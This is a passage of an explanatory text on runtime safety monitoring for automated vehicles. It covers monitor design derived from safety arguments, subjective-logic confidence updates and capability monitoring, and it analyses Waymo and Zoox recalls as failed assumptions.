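In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023) decide what to monitor by starting from the safety argument, rather than from the data already available, as teams often do. For each claim, assumption or piece of evidence, they ask what could happen during operation to defeat it. They write the answer as a challenge, identify the evidence that would support the challenge, and then define what to monitor and when to raise an alarm. They illustrate the method with a component that detects objects around a vehicle.

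| Part of the argument | Possible challenge | What to monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse on the road | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | Misses per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10 percent |
| The tests cover the operating conditions | Real conditions differ from those predicted | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
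| The test platform represents the vehicle | Somebody has changed the vehicle | Reports of changes to sensors or processors | A report arrives |
| The development process was sound | Different software is now running | Software version | The version is not an approved one |

The 10 percent margin works in this example because the detector did much better in testing than required. The alarm therefore comes while the vehicle still meets the requirement, and the team has time to investigate.

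When a trigger occurs, engineers work out which parts of the argument it affects. They either write a rebuttal or take action, such as lowering the fleet's speed limit, keeping it out of certain conditions or grounding it. A rebuttal might be that other sensors made up for the missed detections, or that the conditions were so unusual that they are unlikely to recur. The second rebuttal is a new assumption, which the team should also record and monitor.

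The method documents the reason for each monitor, which helps a reviewer see what is missing. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy demonstrated it on a simplified example and left trials by independent engineers to future work. The method also produces no monitor for a challenge that the team doesn't think of.

Some of the monitors are hard to build. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian cannot report the miss. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators*, discuss this problem for a pedestrian crossing and suggest indirect measures, such as the perception network's uncertainty about its output, together with the weather, the time of day and the car's speed. Relying on the network's uncertainty adds the assumption that it is high when the network is wrong. The fleet's operator could check this assumption on a sample of hand-labelled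 recordings.

### Updating confidence with subjective logic

An SPI normally gives a yes or no answer, but evidence for a claim can also be strong, weak or nearly absent. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, express this with three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Given r observations in favour of a claim, s against it and a fixed weight W, let n = r + s + W. Each of the three numbers is then a share of n:

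b = r / n, d = s / n, u = W / n

W is usually 2 and determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence accumulates. In one example, a neural network detected 2,334 traffic cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. The uncertainty was then increased because the test data might not be good enough.

In simulated driving, a monitor examined ten camera frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each group of ten frames produced its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which updated the original opinion in two steps:

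1. Add the new observations to the old ones, which reduces uncertainty.
2. Move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations.

The second step deliberately departs from ordinary statistics. Suppose two of the ten frames are violations and belief starts from the test results, without the added uncertainty. The first step alone would lower belief only from 0.956 to 0.955, because ten frames are few compared with 2,440 cones. The ten frames have a disbelief of 2/12, or 0.17. If the second step reduces belief by that share, belief falls to about 0.80, and ten clean frames afterwards raise it by less than 0.001. An operator would notice such a drop immediately, but could no longer read the number as an estimate of how often the network detects cones.

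Herd and Heinemann tried the method on three simulated drives:

| Drive | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| Repeated violations | Uncertainty fell and disbelief rose, so belief ended lower |
| No violations | Uncertainty fell gradually and belief rose |
| A short drive at night | Some uncertainty remained because there was too little evidence |

A yes-or-no indicator would have given the same result for the uneventful drive and for a night drive too short to contain a violation, but here an engineer can see that the night drive needs more data.

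The simulator provided the position of every cone, information that a car on a real road doesn't have. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although a car approaching a half-hidden cone may miss it in thirty frames in a row for the same reason. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge this and plan to model the dependence. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, so that the fleet doesn't switch back and forth between restrictions.

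### Monitoring the vehicle's own capabilities

The safe following distance also depends on the car itself braking at 4 m/s², as its developers promise. A car can monitor its own braking more directly than other drivers' behaviour. *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) argues that an automated vehicle needs an explicit model of its own capabilities so that it can adapt its driving when they decline. If only 3 m/s² could be guaranteed, the car in the earlier example would need a gap of 58.8 metres instead of 40.4. Such tactical changes can take seconds, so critical failures may also need a separate, much faster fallback.

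In *A Prototypical Expert-Driven Approach Towards Capability-Based Monitoring of Automated Driving Systems*, Schubert, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) built a monitor of this kind for a research vehicle. They divided the capability of controlling speed into accelerating, decelerating and estimating the vehicle's motion, and linked these to the motors, brakes and sensors they depend on. A Bayesian network then calculates how a problem in one part affects the whole manoeuvre. Both the brakes and the electric motors can slow the vehicle, so the network has to represent both.

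Experts supplied the rules for how strongly one part affects another. The team ran the monitor on recorded vehicle data and warned that relying on experts' intuition would be a serious concern in a released product. Because the links are explicit, an engineer can at least replace each estimate with a measurement later.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Robotaxi companies already collect fleet data on a large scale, and their recall filings partly show how they act on it. They write these filings to meet a legal requirement, so the filings contain less detail than an engineering report would.

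In the US, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has features that keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had caused no such problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts the intentions of others. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

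| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through field monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate an increased rate of such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee decides on an urgent software fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

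Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The file points to a failed assumption. The software prioritized moving out of the way over waiting for the bus, which is harmless only if the prediction never treats a waiting car as an obstruction. The new prediction method broke that condition, and the fix reversed the priority. The prediction may also have contained a programming error, but the file doesn't mention one. It is unclear from the file whether anyone had recorded the condition. If someone had recorded it and linked it to the prediction software, a change-impact review might have found the conflict before the release.

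According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the Austin school district reported 19 such incidents, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November offering reassurance about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but a missing update cannot explain the incident of 12 January 2026 described in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

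The assumption that the remote assistant would answer correctly failed here. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, so it is still unclear why the answer was wrong. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. There is too little information to tell how many of the incidents share a cause.

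These incidents also affect the choice of SPI. An indicator that counted every illegal pass, whatever its cause, would have included the January incident, but Waymo would have missed it by counting only cars that moved because their software classified them as obstructing a bus.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes ask a human to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park.

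The rule for dark signals seems to have worked, so this looks like a failed assumption about staffing. Waymo apparently expected few enough requests at any moment for its staff to answer them promptly. According to IoT Insider, the company acknowledged that the disruption had exposed limits in processes designed during its early deployment. This is the same independence problem as in the rule of three. Requests from separate broken traffic lights arrive at different times, but a power cut produces them all at once. A simulated power cut could have revealed this problem, but the average response time over an ordinary month would not have.

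Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross affected junctions more decisively. That would reduce requests in the next power cut, but perhaps not in an earthquake or a mobile network failure, when many cars may also need help at once. The figure of 7,000 crossings does not show how many cars waited or for how long. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, argues that Waymo should disclose much more about such incidents.

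### Robotaxi recalls in 2026

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, before a permanent fix was ready, Waymo began restricting the ODD, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The perception software evidently recognised the danger, but Waymo doesn't explain whether developers had specified slowing down as a sufficient response or had specified a stop that the software failed to carry out. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the cause was a failed assumption or an implementation fault.

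According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and later recalled 3,871 vehicles.

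Waymo attributes the May events to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a specification insufficiency, based on the assumption that the other hazards were worse, and the second would be a performance insufficiency. The remedy addresses both, but Waymo's wording leaves open which applied to each car.

The updated cars returned to the freeways on 25 June. In November, Waymo issued two more recalls, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One recall concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred Waymo from its freeways a few days earlier. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that three cars had driven into construction zones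 near Burlingame on separate occasions (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo described the circumstances of the closed-lane recall as unusual and was still developing a remedy.

The software update installed in June therefore did not remove every way a car could enter a closed lane. Any claim in Waymo's safety case that it had done so would now need revision. The published information is not detailed enough to establish whether the cause was the same as in May, or whether the cars misread the officers' signals or gave them too little priority. Published information is similarly limited for the robotaxi company Zoox, which recalled its software in July because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*).

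### Assumptions that nobody recorded

A monitor checks only what somebody thought to record. For example, an indicator for braking distances would not have revealed that a waiting robotaxi might move to get out of a school bus's way. Waymo's engineers found that cause by asking why the company's cars were passing more buses than before.

Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs" to detect some of these gaps. One raises an alarm when a loss occurs although none of the indicators lower in the safety case has crossed its threshold. Another raises an alarm when a high-level indicator crosses its threshold but none of the indicators below it has. In both cases the team knows that an indicator is missing and has to investigate the incident to find out which. Because the first kind of alarm comes after a loss, it can only prevent a repetition.

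Teams can also search for anomalies before anything goes wrong. *Towards Continuous Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems* (Schleiss, Carella and Kurzidem, 2022) proposes monitors that help a vehicle detect when it may be exposed to a hazard nobody has identified yet. The vehicle would react immediately, and its developers would then start to redesign it. Across a fleet, analysts could look for places where cars hesitate unusually often, or for sensor data unlike anything in the training set. Most of what they find will be harmless, so people have to sort through it, as with the jaywalker reports from Uber's operators before the Tempe crash.

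An anomaly search also depends on what the cars store. If they upload recordings only when a measurement crosses a known threshold, analysts will have little data about dangers that no threshold covers. Keeping a random sample of uneventful driving as well would give them data to search for those dangers.
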